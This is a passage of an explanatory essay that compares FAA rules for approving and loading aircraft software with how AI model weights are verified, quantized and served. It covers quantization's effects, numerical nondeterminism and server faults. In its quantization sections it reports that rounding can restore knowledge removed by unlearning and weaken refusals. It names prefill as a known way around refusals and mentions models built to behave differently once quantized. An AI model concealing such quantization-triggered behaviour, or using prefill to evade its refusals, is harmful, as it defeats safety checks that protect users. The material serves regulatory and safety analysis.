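Before approving field-loadable software, FAA staff had to confirm that the developer had verified the software and hardware together, on the type of computer for which it wanted approval. The combination needed approval even if the software and the computer had each been approved separately. Staff also had to confirm that someone would keep track of the approved combination, which could include the part numbers of the software and hardware, the model of aircraft or engine, and the serial number.

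Aircraft often have two or more computers doing the same job, in case one fails. The applicant therefore had to state whether those computers could run different software versions at the same time, and whether the aircraft could fly if the software loaded on one computer but not on another.

Mechanics were to verify the software's part number before and after maintenance. If they could not verify a load, perhaps because the CRC failed or the part number was wrong, the system should not count as functional and the airline should not dispatch the aircraft. The order thus treated an unverified copy like a bad one, even though it might have been perfect. The one exception was that airlines could in some cases disable the affected equipment and fly under their minimum equipment list, which names the items an aircraft may fly without.

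### When identical bits were not enough

The same 2003 order had a chapter on companies that wanted to sell approved software as a replacement part. A company could get approval by showing "identicality", the FAA's term for a design being identical to one it had already approved. The FAA conceded that software did not fit the traditional concept of a part. A disk only carried the software, and the loaded software itself needed approval.

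A company licensed by the holder of the original approval could rely on the licensing agreement. A company without a licence had to prove that its software was exactly the same, using "some form of bit-by-bit check", and that it had access to all the design and development data behind the original approval, including the requirements and source code. Any later change it made to the design would count as major.

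The FAA gave two reasons for the second demand. The much better one was to support continued airworthiness, which means keeping an approved product safe throughout its service life. When a fault comes to light, someone has to find it in the source code, correct it and check that the correction has broken nothing else. A company with only the executable code is badly placed to do this. The other reason was to demonstrate that the development process was identical, which is hard to defend, since an exact copy has the same history whoever sells it. Without the need to fix later faults, the demand would look excessive, because two bit-identical programs running on the same computer are equally safe, whatever documents their sellers own.

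This applies fairly directly to a company that downloads an AI model's weights from a public site. The company can use a hash to confirm that it has the same model as the original developer, but it may have none of the training data, test results or records it would need to investigate a failure. It is better off than an airline supplier with an unexplained binary because it can still train the model further or put filters around it, but it would do so without much of the original evidence.

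### Where the rules are now

In March 2018, the FAA removed these chapters and the rest of chapters 5 to 16 from the order. It said it wanted to eliminate duplication and conflict, and that the topics were either now in two advisory circulars, AC 20-115D and AC 00-69, or had been dropped. It did not list what had happened to each topic.

The first of those circulars is the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). It reduces field loading to a few lines that supplement DO-178. Under this guidance, developers should protect the software against corruption and partial loading, make sure its part number can be verified once it is in the equipment, and prevent anyone from accidentally enabling the loading function in flight. The circular also has a short section on software that airlines may modify themselves. Its field loading section does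 not mention identicality, although the 2015 production circular still lists identicality as a basis for approving replacement parts in general.

The FAA's *Software Management During Aircraft Maintenance* (2017) told airlines and repair shops to check after every load that the aircraft was in the correct software configuration. Mechanics could not assume that a computer loaded in the workshop had the right software, because nobody could be sure which aircraft it would end up in. The approved configuration could differ between aircraft, and one might need a different revision from the one the computer's manufacturer specified. Installed software almost always counted as an aircraft part and needed the same records. The main exception was passenger entertainment, such as films and games.

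The FAA published a draft revision of the circular in 2022 and issued a revised circular in August 2023. The draft kept these rules and tightened another. The 2017 version let software that arrived electronically bypass the inspection that airlines give to incoming parts, but the draft made checking digital signatures part of that inspection. A digital signature lets the recipient confirm who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, which a CRC cannot do.

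CASA, Australia's civil aviation regulator, similarly defines software installation as loading the software and verifying that the "correct software is in the correct target hardware and location". Guidance from New Zealand CAA (2025) links software configuration to the legal definition of "airworthy condition". On that view, a flawless copy of the wrong version is an airworthiness problem as well as a paperwork one.

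Over three decades, the emphasis has moved from whether a copy was made correctly to whether the right copy is in the right place. The change is less clear-cut than this suggests, because the 1993 circular already called for the correct version, and it addressed factories while the later ones address airlines. But a computer can now do most of the work of checking a copy, while establishing what software each aircraft should have still takes records and sometimes a mechanic.

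### How far does this carry over to AI models?

A data centre could easily make the same comparison. It could keep a list of approved combinations of weights and equipment and automatically check each server against it, using hashes where an airline uses CRCs and part numbers. Under an equivalent of the dispatch rule, a server that could not verify what it had loaded would either receive no user requests until somebody fixed the problem or run with the affected feature turned off.

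Hardware is harder to handle for AI models than for aircraft. An aircraft's computer may stay the same for years, so the list of approved hardware and software combinations is short and changes slowly. An AI company may use several kinds of chip and update its inference software often. With three kinds of chip, five versions of the inference software and two levels of precision, there are 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 combinations, and each new software version adds six more. Under the 2003 rule, the developer would have to verify the model on all of them. A regulator could let the developer test only some combinations and argue that the others are equivalent, but the developer would need evidence of how much the model's answers differ across combinations.

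The inspector's records would also need to change. A flight-control computer has a serial number and stays in one aircraft until a mechanic removes it. A large AI service may send consecutive requests to different machines and start or stop deployments as demand changes, so the records would have to show what each machine was running at any given time. This is a lot of data, but companies that run large computing services already keep extensive logs.

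The more serious difficulty is that nobody can trace a requirement into the weights. A developer can write requirements, such as that the model must not help anyone make a nerve agent. It can supply the weights and inference software as the executable code, along with an index of their versions. The nearest thing to source code is the training program and its data. But training a large model again would be very expensive and would usually produce different weights, so an inspector could not rebuild the model to confirm that this program and data produced it. Even a complete description of the training would not show which of the model's billions of weights make it refuse.

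This problem affects the inspection of copies as well as the type certificate. An inspector can compare two files without understanding either, but traceability determines what happens when they do not match. Under the FAA's circular on DO-178, a developer that modifies old software analyses the effect of the change to decide what to verify again. On the factory floor, authorised staff may review a nonconforming part and accept it, after deciding whether this amounts to a minor or major change in the design. An engineer can often calculate whether a slightly thin panel is strong enough. No comparable calculation exists for weights that are slightly off, so the developer would have to test the model again or reject the copy. Exact matching is therefore more important for AI models than for aircraft parts, and it is also much cheaper.

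The FAA approves some software without fully tracing requirements through it. For Level D software, the type design leaves out the design description and the source code. In its 2003 order, the FAA explained that the main aim at this level was to investigate thoroughly what the software does and to control its configuration. The developer had to show that the executable code met the high-level requirements, but not the detailed requirements beneath them. An AI developer can offer roughly this kind of evidence today by testing a model's behaviour extensively and recording which version it tested.

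However, Level D is only for software whose failure would have a minor effect, and people propose licences for advanced AI because they fear much worse effects. An agency could adopt aviation's conformity checks almost unchanged and know exactly which model each data centre was running, but it would still lack the evidence about the model's inner workings that the FAA expects for the most critical software. This gap is one reason aviation bodies are developing separate standards for machine learning.

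## Is a quantized model a copy or a new design?

A hash can reveal weights that changed by accident, but companies also change nearly every weight on purpose when they quantize a model. Quantization lowers the precision of the weights so that the model runs on fewer or cheaper chips. The quantized file has a different hash from the original and few numbers in common with it, but users may still see the same model name and get similar answers.

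### Rounding four weights

Take the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.04 and 0.12. To store each one in 4 bits, the software chooses a step size and rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of it. A signed 4-bit integer runs from −8 to 7, so the software can divide the largest weight, 0.70, by 7 and get a step of 0.1. It then stores the integers 7, −3, 0 and 1, and the model calculates with 0.7, −0.3, 0 and 0.1. In general, a weight *w* with step Δ becomes

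Q(*w*) = Δ × round(*w*/Δ)

and moves by at most half a step.

The third weight has been rounded to zero. Suppose the model multiplies the four weights by the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1 and adds the results. The original weights give 0.32 and the rounded ones give 0.2. At 8 bits the integers go up to 127, so the step shrinks to about 0.0055 and the same sum comes to 0.3197. A real model adds thousands of terms at a time, and many but not all of the rounding errors cancel.

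If the whole model shared one step size, a single unusually large weight would increase it for every weight, so the software normally gives each small group of weights its own. Storing a 16-bit step size for every 128 weights adds about 1.1 gigabytes to the 35 gigabytes that 70 billion weights occupy at 4 bits.

In post-training quantization, as *Machine Learning* (2025) defines it, developers train the model at full precision and then round its weights. Some post-training methods round each weight to the nearest step. Others, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text called calibration data through the model and use the results to reduce the error from rounding. In quantization-aware training, developers imitate the lower precision during training so that the final weights tolerate rounding.

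The inference software can also quantize numbers that are not in the weights file. These include activations, which are the intermediate results for each input, and the cache, which stores some of those results so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. In *Animal Re-Identification on Microcontrollers* (2025), the developers converted both weights and activations to 8-bit integers because the software on their small processor could not run ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Some inference software also loads a 16-bit file and rounds the weights in memory, so the file on disk still has its approved hash even though the model is running on different numbers.

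### One recipe, one new design

A developer that quantizes a model once and sends the file to twenty data centres has created a new design, because all twenty have the same rounded weights. The quantized file can be copied as perfectly as the original.

The result would be different if each data centre quantized the model itself with whatever calibration text it had. The company could end up with twenty slightly different files under one name, and the differences between them would be production differences. It can avoid this by quantizing centrally and recording the new file's hash. If the model is quantized at run time, there may be no new file to hash, so the specification has to name the settings and somebody has to check them on the servers.

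The calibration data belongs in the specification as well. *Q-resafe* (2025) describes tests of a model's safety before and after quantization with three kinds of calibration data: ordinary, useful text; ten handwritten examples that encourage obedience but contain nothing openly toxic; and harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. An inspector cannot tell from a label such as "4-bit" which kind was used.

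### Does quantization have an appreciable effect?

Quantization changes nearly every weight, but it could still be a minor change under aviation's test of "no appreciable effect", depending on how it affects the model's behaviour.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two models at several precisions before any unlearning. One was trained on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels and related fan pages. Answers were scored out of 100 for their overlap with reference answers. On questions about material the models were later supposed to keep, the news model scored 55.2 at full precision, 54.1 at 8 bits and 48.2 at 4 bits. The book model scored 66.9, 65.7 and 50.5. Rounding to 8 bits lowered each model's score by about 2%, while rounding to 4 bits lowered the news model's score by 13% and the book model's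 by 25%.

These figures suggest that 8-bit quantization is close to harmless, but other scores in the same table fell further. When the news model was given the beginning of an article from its training data, its score for reproducing the rest word for word fell from 58.4 to 40.8 at 8 bits. The book model's score on questions about the novels fell from 59.4 to 45.1. Whether a regulator considers the change minor could therefore depend on which tests it looks at.

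Whether the model still refuses dangerous requests matters more for licensing. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), which summarises earlier research, quantization usually weakens safety and the ability to follow instructions. But the effect on refusals does not always grow steadily as precision falls. Compression can unintentionally make a model refuse more, as well as less, and moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. Refusing more is not necessarily an improvement, since the model may start rejecting harmless questions that sound dangerous.

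Quantization can make a model more or less safe. Training a model further for a particular job can weaken its refusals, and *Q-realign* (2026) describes a method that chooses quantization settings for each layer to restore them. The method did this for a model with 7 billion weights in under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Two 4-bit versions of the same model could therefore differ in safety because their developers rounded the weights differently.

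A good score for general ability is therefore weak evidence of safety, as *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) argues. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, of which 100 ask for something dangerous. If quantization made the model answer 30 of those instead of refusing, and changed nothing else, the overall score would fall by only 0.3 percentage points, so refusals need to be tested separately.

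Even a separate test can mislead if the regulator compares only averages. Suppose the original and the quantized model each refuse 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests. They may refuse the same requests, or the quantized model may answer 20 that the original refused and refuse 20 that the original answered. The regulator should run the same requests through both models and count the refusals that turned into answers. Because model outputs are partly random, some responses will change even between two runs of the original, so the regulator should also measure those changes as a baseline.

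*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) uses a stricter control, comparing 4-bit rounding with random noise of the same size. It also uses prefill, a known way around refusals in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. If random noise did as much damage as rounding, the problem would be that the model's refusals were fragile, and a better quantization method might not help much. If rounding did more damage, the regulator would have to examine the quantization method. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) argues that safety training may be vulnerable to many generic disturbances, including quantization, random changes to weights and hardware faults.

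A developer or an attacker can also deliberately prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and differently once somebody quantizes it.

### When forgotten knowledge came back

The strongest evidence against treating quantization as minor by default comes from unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge, such as copyrighted books or private addresses, from a trained model. Retraining without the material is usually too expensive, so the developer trains the model a little further, penalising it for reproducing that material and, in most versions, rewarding it for retaining its other knowledge.

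Zhang and colleagues tested six methods for making a model forget certain knowledge. Before quantization, models trained with the methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit quantization, they retained 83%. Results at 8 bits stayed close to those at full precision.

In one of the Harry Potter tests, the original model scored 99.8 for continuing passages word for word, and unlearning reduced this to 13.0. When the researchers rounded the unlearned model to 4 bits, its score rose to 75.6. The original model scored 85.3 after the same rounding, so quantization had undone most of the unlearning.

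They also quantized models that had never trained on the material to be forgotten. The corresponding score for the book version fell from 14.3 to 13.6, so quantizing did not create knowledge of the novels. The unlearned model's weights must still have contained that knowledge, even though tests at full precision had failed to find it.

Rounding can erase the very small weight changes that developers make during unlearning to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose they move one of the four weights above from 0.12 to 0.11. With a step of 0.1, both values round to 0.1, so the edit disappears. With the 8-bit step of about 0.0055, the old weight rounds to 22 steps and the new one to 20, so the edit survives.

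A tiny change can alter the rounded value of a weight near the boundary between two steps, so Zhang and colleagues were slightly too strict when they wrote that a weight has to move by more than a full step to show up after rounding. If the weights are spread evenly, a shift of 0.01 with a step of 0.1 will change the rounded value of about one weight in ten. The other nine will round to the same values as before the unlearning.

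On the news data, the more careful rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave much the same results as rounding to the nearest step. Their calibration data usually comes from general text such as Wikipedia, which does nothing in particular to preserve an edit about something else.

The researchers then tried to make the edits survive 4-bit rounding by enlarging them and confining them to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With one unlearning method, the score for reproducing the novels was 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after it, compared with 75.6 after rounding without the fix. With another method, however, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 at full precision. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the technique was very sensitive to its settings, so it is a partial remedy at best.

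Quantization could undermine any regulatory approval that relies on a small, late change to the weights. A developer might remove knowledge of how to make a pathogen, pass the regulator's tests at 16 bits and then serve the model at 4 bits. Aviation regulators automatically treat a change as significant if it invalidates assumptions behind the original certification, and quantization could invalidate the assumption that the knowledge was gone. Safety training that works through similarly small changes might be vulnerable too, although the unlearning experiments did not test that.

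### How aviation moves a trained model onto an aircraft

Aviation engineers face the same problem when they train a neural network on a large computer and then install it on a small one. Gauffriau and Pagetti, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wrote in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) that the trained model should be "exactly reproduced" on the aircraft's hardware. They objected to the usual commercial software, which at run time allocates work to the available chips and may quantize some calculations. They considered this acceptable for mainstream products but "a blocking point for highly safety-critical applications".

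Moving a model can introduce errors other than rounding. Gauffriau and Pagetti compared how two popular training programs, Keras and PyTorch, perform an operation that shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window. When the image needs extra cells around its edge, Keras adds them only on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch adds them on all sides. An engineer who converts a model from one program to the other without correcting for this will get a different calculation, even with identical weights at full precision.

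Exact reproduction is also hard. When Gauffriau and Pagetti ran 100 random inputs through PyTorch and through their own version on an Nvidia chip, the results were very close but not identical, with an average difference of about one part in ten million. They could not determine exactly which algorithm PyTorch used for one of the operations.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative for cases where bit-for-bit replication is too demanding. The designers state how much error the function can tolerate and train a model with less error than that. The implementers may then introduce more error, as long as the total stays within the stated limit.

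Their estimator of a helicopter's weight shows how this works. The requirement was an average error of at most 0.07, on the scale of the model's output, and the trained model achieved 0.053. For any input, the installed version's error is at most the trained model's error plus the difference between the two versions. If that difference never exceeds ε, then

average error of installed version ≤ 0.053 + ε

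and the requirement still holds as long as ε is at most 0.017. Other requirements were stricter, and the strictest allowed a difference of only 0.008. The implementers can check this by comparing the two versions' outputs, without knowing the true weight of any helicopter.

Valot and colleagues tested this model on 4,288 samples and tested a second model, which calculates loads on the aircraft, on 2,000. Both models were trained at 32-bit precision. The table gives the largest difference from the trained model at each precision.

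| Number format | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load model (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
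| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

Two of the failures are odd because their published error, 0.01, is below the load model's limit of 0.015. The errors are published to only one significant digit, so these two may have been rounded down.

Even so, the number of bits is a poor basis for approval. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them to cover a wide range of sizes and fewer for precision, and it failed for both models. The 14-bit format passed for one model and failed for the other. Accepting any format with 16 bits or more would have let through two bad implementations, and requiring exact replication would have excluded several good ones.

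Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA, the European aviation regulator, already expects developers to document every transformation between training and use and to show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If the hardware or software platform changes, the earlier certification does not carry over automatically, and the developer must analyse which findings the change affects. The paper adds that engineers have to assess an installed model's fidelity after integration and cannot verify it one component at a time.

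The industry standard for this work is unfinished. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August 2025 presentation, reported that the joint committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting information.

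The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. It will go no higher than Level C, one step above the Level D that the FAA applies to software with minor failure effects. Chat models usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers, and the committee is leaving that for a second edition. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is also uneasy about the draft because it emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. That concern seems right for a quantized model, since a flawless record of the original's training would not have revealed that quantization could restore its forgotten knowledge.

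### Approving several precisions together

An AI regulator could borrow the idea of a margin, but a numerical limit alone would not be enough. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the regulator could compare these probabilities at two precisions. Suppose that, whatever the preceding text, the chance that the next fragment falls in any given set differs by at most δ between the two versions. Over an answer of *T* fragments, the chance of any particular kind of answer can then differ by at most *T* × δ.

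This guarantee is valid but loose. If δ is 0.0001 and the answer has 500 fragments, the limit is 0.05. A model that gave dangerous instructions once in a thousand attempts before quantization could then give them 51 times in a thousand and still be within the limit. To keep the increase below one in a thousand, δ would have to be 2 in a million, and that bound would have to hold after every possible text, which nobody can test.

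The margin is more useful when it applies to behaviour. Suppose a licence allows a model to comply with at most 2% of the dangerous requests in a test, and the original complies with 1.2%. A quantized version can then exceed the original's rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. A developer who wants to offer a very compressed version has to start with a model that is safer than the licence requires, just as the helicopter engineers started with a more accurate one.

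A regulator could approve a family of precisions on this basis if the developer fully specified each version, including its number format, rounding method, calibration data and any quantization at run time. The regulator should test every version, because refusals don't weaken steadily as precision falls and a safe 4-bit version doesn't prove that the 8-bit version is safe. Any protection that relies on removing knowledge from the model needs a separate test at each precision. The regulator should also test each version against known attacks such as prefill, since a version may refuse plain requests and still be easier to trick.

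The calculation used for missing bolts can also estimate how much testing a quantized model would need. If a developer draws 2,995 dangerous requests at random from a large set, and the quantized model answers none that the original refused, the regulator can be 95% confident that such failures affect fewer than one in a thousand requests in that set. Testing five precisions would require about 15,000 answers, plus repeated runs of the original as a baseline. Producing and sorting the answers would take little compute, but experts would still have to write good requests and check doubtful answers. The result would apply only to requests like those in the set, and attackers will look for other kinds.

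Until a developer has such evidence, the regulator should treat 4-bit quantization as a major change. The case for treating an 8-bit version as a minor change is stronger, but some of Zhang and colleagues' scores fell at 8 bits, which is enough reason to ask for the tests first. Once a family has approval, a new version made by the same method could go through the simpler procedure for minor changes if its results stay within the margin. If they don't, the developer would have to improve the model or seek approval for a major change.

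## Can identical weights behave differently on different servers?

Two servers can hold bit-identical weights, run them at the same precision and still answer the same question differently. The software may pick different words at random, the machines may round the same sum differently, or one server may be faulty. A user who sees only the two answers can't tell which is the cause.

### Randomness by design

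Inference software generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At lower values it favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely one.

The temperature is part of the design, and a wrong value can seriously degrade the model's output. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, found that misuse of such settings caused a significant portion of the odd test scores people reported for one of its models. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 on its own service whenever the model reasons before answering.

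Every deployment built to the same specification shares this randomness, so under the sorting test it is a design matter. A regulator can deal with it by asking each test question many times. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts on average, even with every server working correctly, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

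### Why the order of addition matters

In practice, a model's answers still vary at temperature 0, even though that setting should remove the randomness. The variation comes from rounding, because most of a model's arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits.

A computer that keeps three significant decimal digits can get different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4 depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The exact total is 1,008, so both results are slightly wrong. The BF16 format, which many language models use, keeps the equivalent of between two and three decimal digits.

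A model's sums have thousands of terms. A chip splits each sum among many small processors, called cores, and then combines their partial totals, so a different split means a different order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that the unpredictable order in which cores finish is mostly not the cause of the variation, though engineers had often blamed it. The lab's engineers multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on one chip and got the same bits every time. A model writing an answer normally uses no operations whose results depend on which core finishes first.

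The main cause is batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. When a batch is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum into more parts to use them. The server gives identical results if it receives the same set of requests again, but no user controls the other requests. A different chip or software version can also change the result.

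### From one token to another answer

These errors are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of one model on the same question. At the same point in their answers, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model's earlier words are part of its input, so after that point the two runs were working from different text and their next words would not necessarily match.

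Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

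Yuan and colleagues tested for effects on accuracy by running four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, at temperature 0 under 12 setups. The setups combined two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips at a time, and three batch sizes. The most sensitive model was a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy in BF16 on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. Its answers to the same problem typically varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of the two models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points.

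The nine-point variation is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each one, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or about 9.1 points, from chance alone. On a test with 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Rounding seems to have reintroduced about as much randomness as temperature 0 was supposed to remove.

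Another of their experiments supports this reading. They used random sampling, gave each model 64 attempts at every AIME problem and compared its average scores across six setups. In BF16, the standard deviation of those averages was below 0.9 points for all four models. With 1,920 attempts per setup (30 problems × 64), chance could account for up to 1.1 points, so these figures give no sign that any setup was consistently better than another. However, all four models were small, and much larger ones may behave differently.

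Later work has looked more closely at individual answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares the probabilities that models assign to tokens, which can shift even when the finished text stays the same, and covers Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in many words at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right. As its title suggests, two runs can get the same total score while getting different questions right. Similarly, a quantized model can refuse as many dangerous requests as the original but not the same ones.

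### The price of exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab also removed the variation by rewriting the numerical routines to add in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, in the part of the model that draws on earlier text, standard software might divide 1,000 items into four groups of 250 one time and a different number of groups the next. The new routine always uses groups of 256, with any remainder in the last group. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

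The new routines were slower than the standard software. In a test of 1,000 short answers from a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first version of the new routines took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The engineers had made little effort to optimise the routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used inference program, adopted the method.

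This works only within one type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the routines still depend on the chip's architecture and proposes a system, ReproFuse, for getting the same results across architectures. A simpler approach is to calculate at higher precision. Yuan and colleagues found that 2.2% of the answers they checked on the 500-problem test diverged in 32-bit arithmetic, compared with over 90% in BF16. But 32-bit arithmetic doubles both memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights at 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation.

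Numerical variation is hard to classify with the sorting test. It arises among deployments that are meant to be the same, which suggests a production difference. But any server with the same chips and software would produce the same result from the same batch, so no server departs from its specification, which doesn't fix the order in which numbers are added. Aircraft drawings deal with similar variation by setting tolerances, so a panel conforms if its thickness is within the stated limits. An AI specification could likewise list the permitted chips and software versions and state how far results may vary among them. I would call variation within those limits part of the design, and anything beyond them a production defect.

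### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude models showed a much more harmful kind of variation in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aims for answers of the same quality from each. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that made some answers worse while the models themselves stayed the same.

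The earliest was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, at first about 0.8%, went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

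On August 25 Anthropic loaded a faulty configuration onto the TPU servers for its own service. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

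The history of the last bug starts in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities at 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits. Two parts of the calculation could then rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote this code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a different bug in a fast approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and models. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected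 that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not say what share of requests either of the TPU bugs affected.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users, but none of these exposed the problem. The company said its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

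An average can easily hide a fault like the first one. As a rough example, suppose a bug affects 0.8% of requests and lowers accuracy on those by 20 percentage points. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.16 points. Nobody would notice this on a 1,000-question test, where the score of a model that gets 70% of questions right can vary by about 1.4 points by chance. Reducing that variation to half the size of the fall would take more than 300,000 questions. But if the tester gave 100 questions to each group of servers separately, chance would account for about 4.6 points, and a 20-point fall in one group would stand out.

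Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the faulty configuration and replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly less efficient one. It also added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the servers its customers use. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

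The misrouted requests were a production failure in aviation's sense, because all Sonnet 4 requests were meant to receive the same treatment and some did not. Although the cause was in shared routing software, it affected only some requests. The missing door-plug bolts similarly resulted in part from Boeing's shared procedures. An inspector who examined any one server would have found it correctly set up for its own purpose. The TPU misconfiguration was also a production failure if, as "misconfiguration" implies, the servers had settings that Anthropic never intended.

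The compiler bug is more like Airbus's L104 software. Anthropic installed the new code deliberately, and every TPU server that received it had the same weakness, although only some batch sizes triggered it. The bug is therefore a design defect in the TPU configuration, and retesting the weights on Nvidia chips would not have revealed it.

### Chips that miscalculate

A chip can also be faulty without producing an error message. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., Google, 2021) reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., Facebook, 2021) traced some missing files to one core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software used this result as a file size, so it treated the files as empty and did not write them.

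Those were general-purpose processors, but AI chips have the same problem. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 Nvidia chips, and attributed six to silent data corruption. That count includes only detected cases. During training, thousands of chips work on a single calculation, so an error can disrupt the whole run. A faulty chip used to answer customers' questions might only make some of the answers worse.

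This is an ordinary manufacturing defect, in which one chip doesn't work as designed but its neighbours do. Hashing the weights on disk would not reveal it, because the file is intact and the error is in the chip's arithmetic.

An engineer can look for a bad chip by repeating a calculation on another chip and comparing the results. With standard software, two healthy chips may show harmless rounding differences because they processed different batches, so a mismatch proves little unless the engineer recreates the entire batch. With routines whose results don't depend on batch size, two healthy chips of the same type running the same software should agree to the last bit, so any mismatch is worth investigating. Finding bad chips is a much better reason than tidiness to accept slower routines, and a company could run this check on a small sample of requests.

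### One model, many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. The same weights at the same precision often give different results on different hosts. Clark (2025), writing in *Provider Variance* for OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to such companies, acknowledges that in theory the results should be the same.

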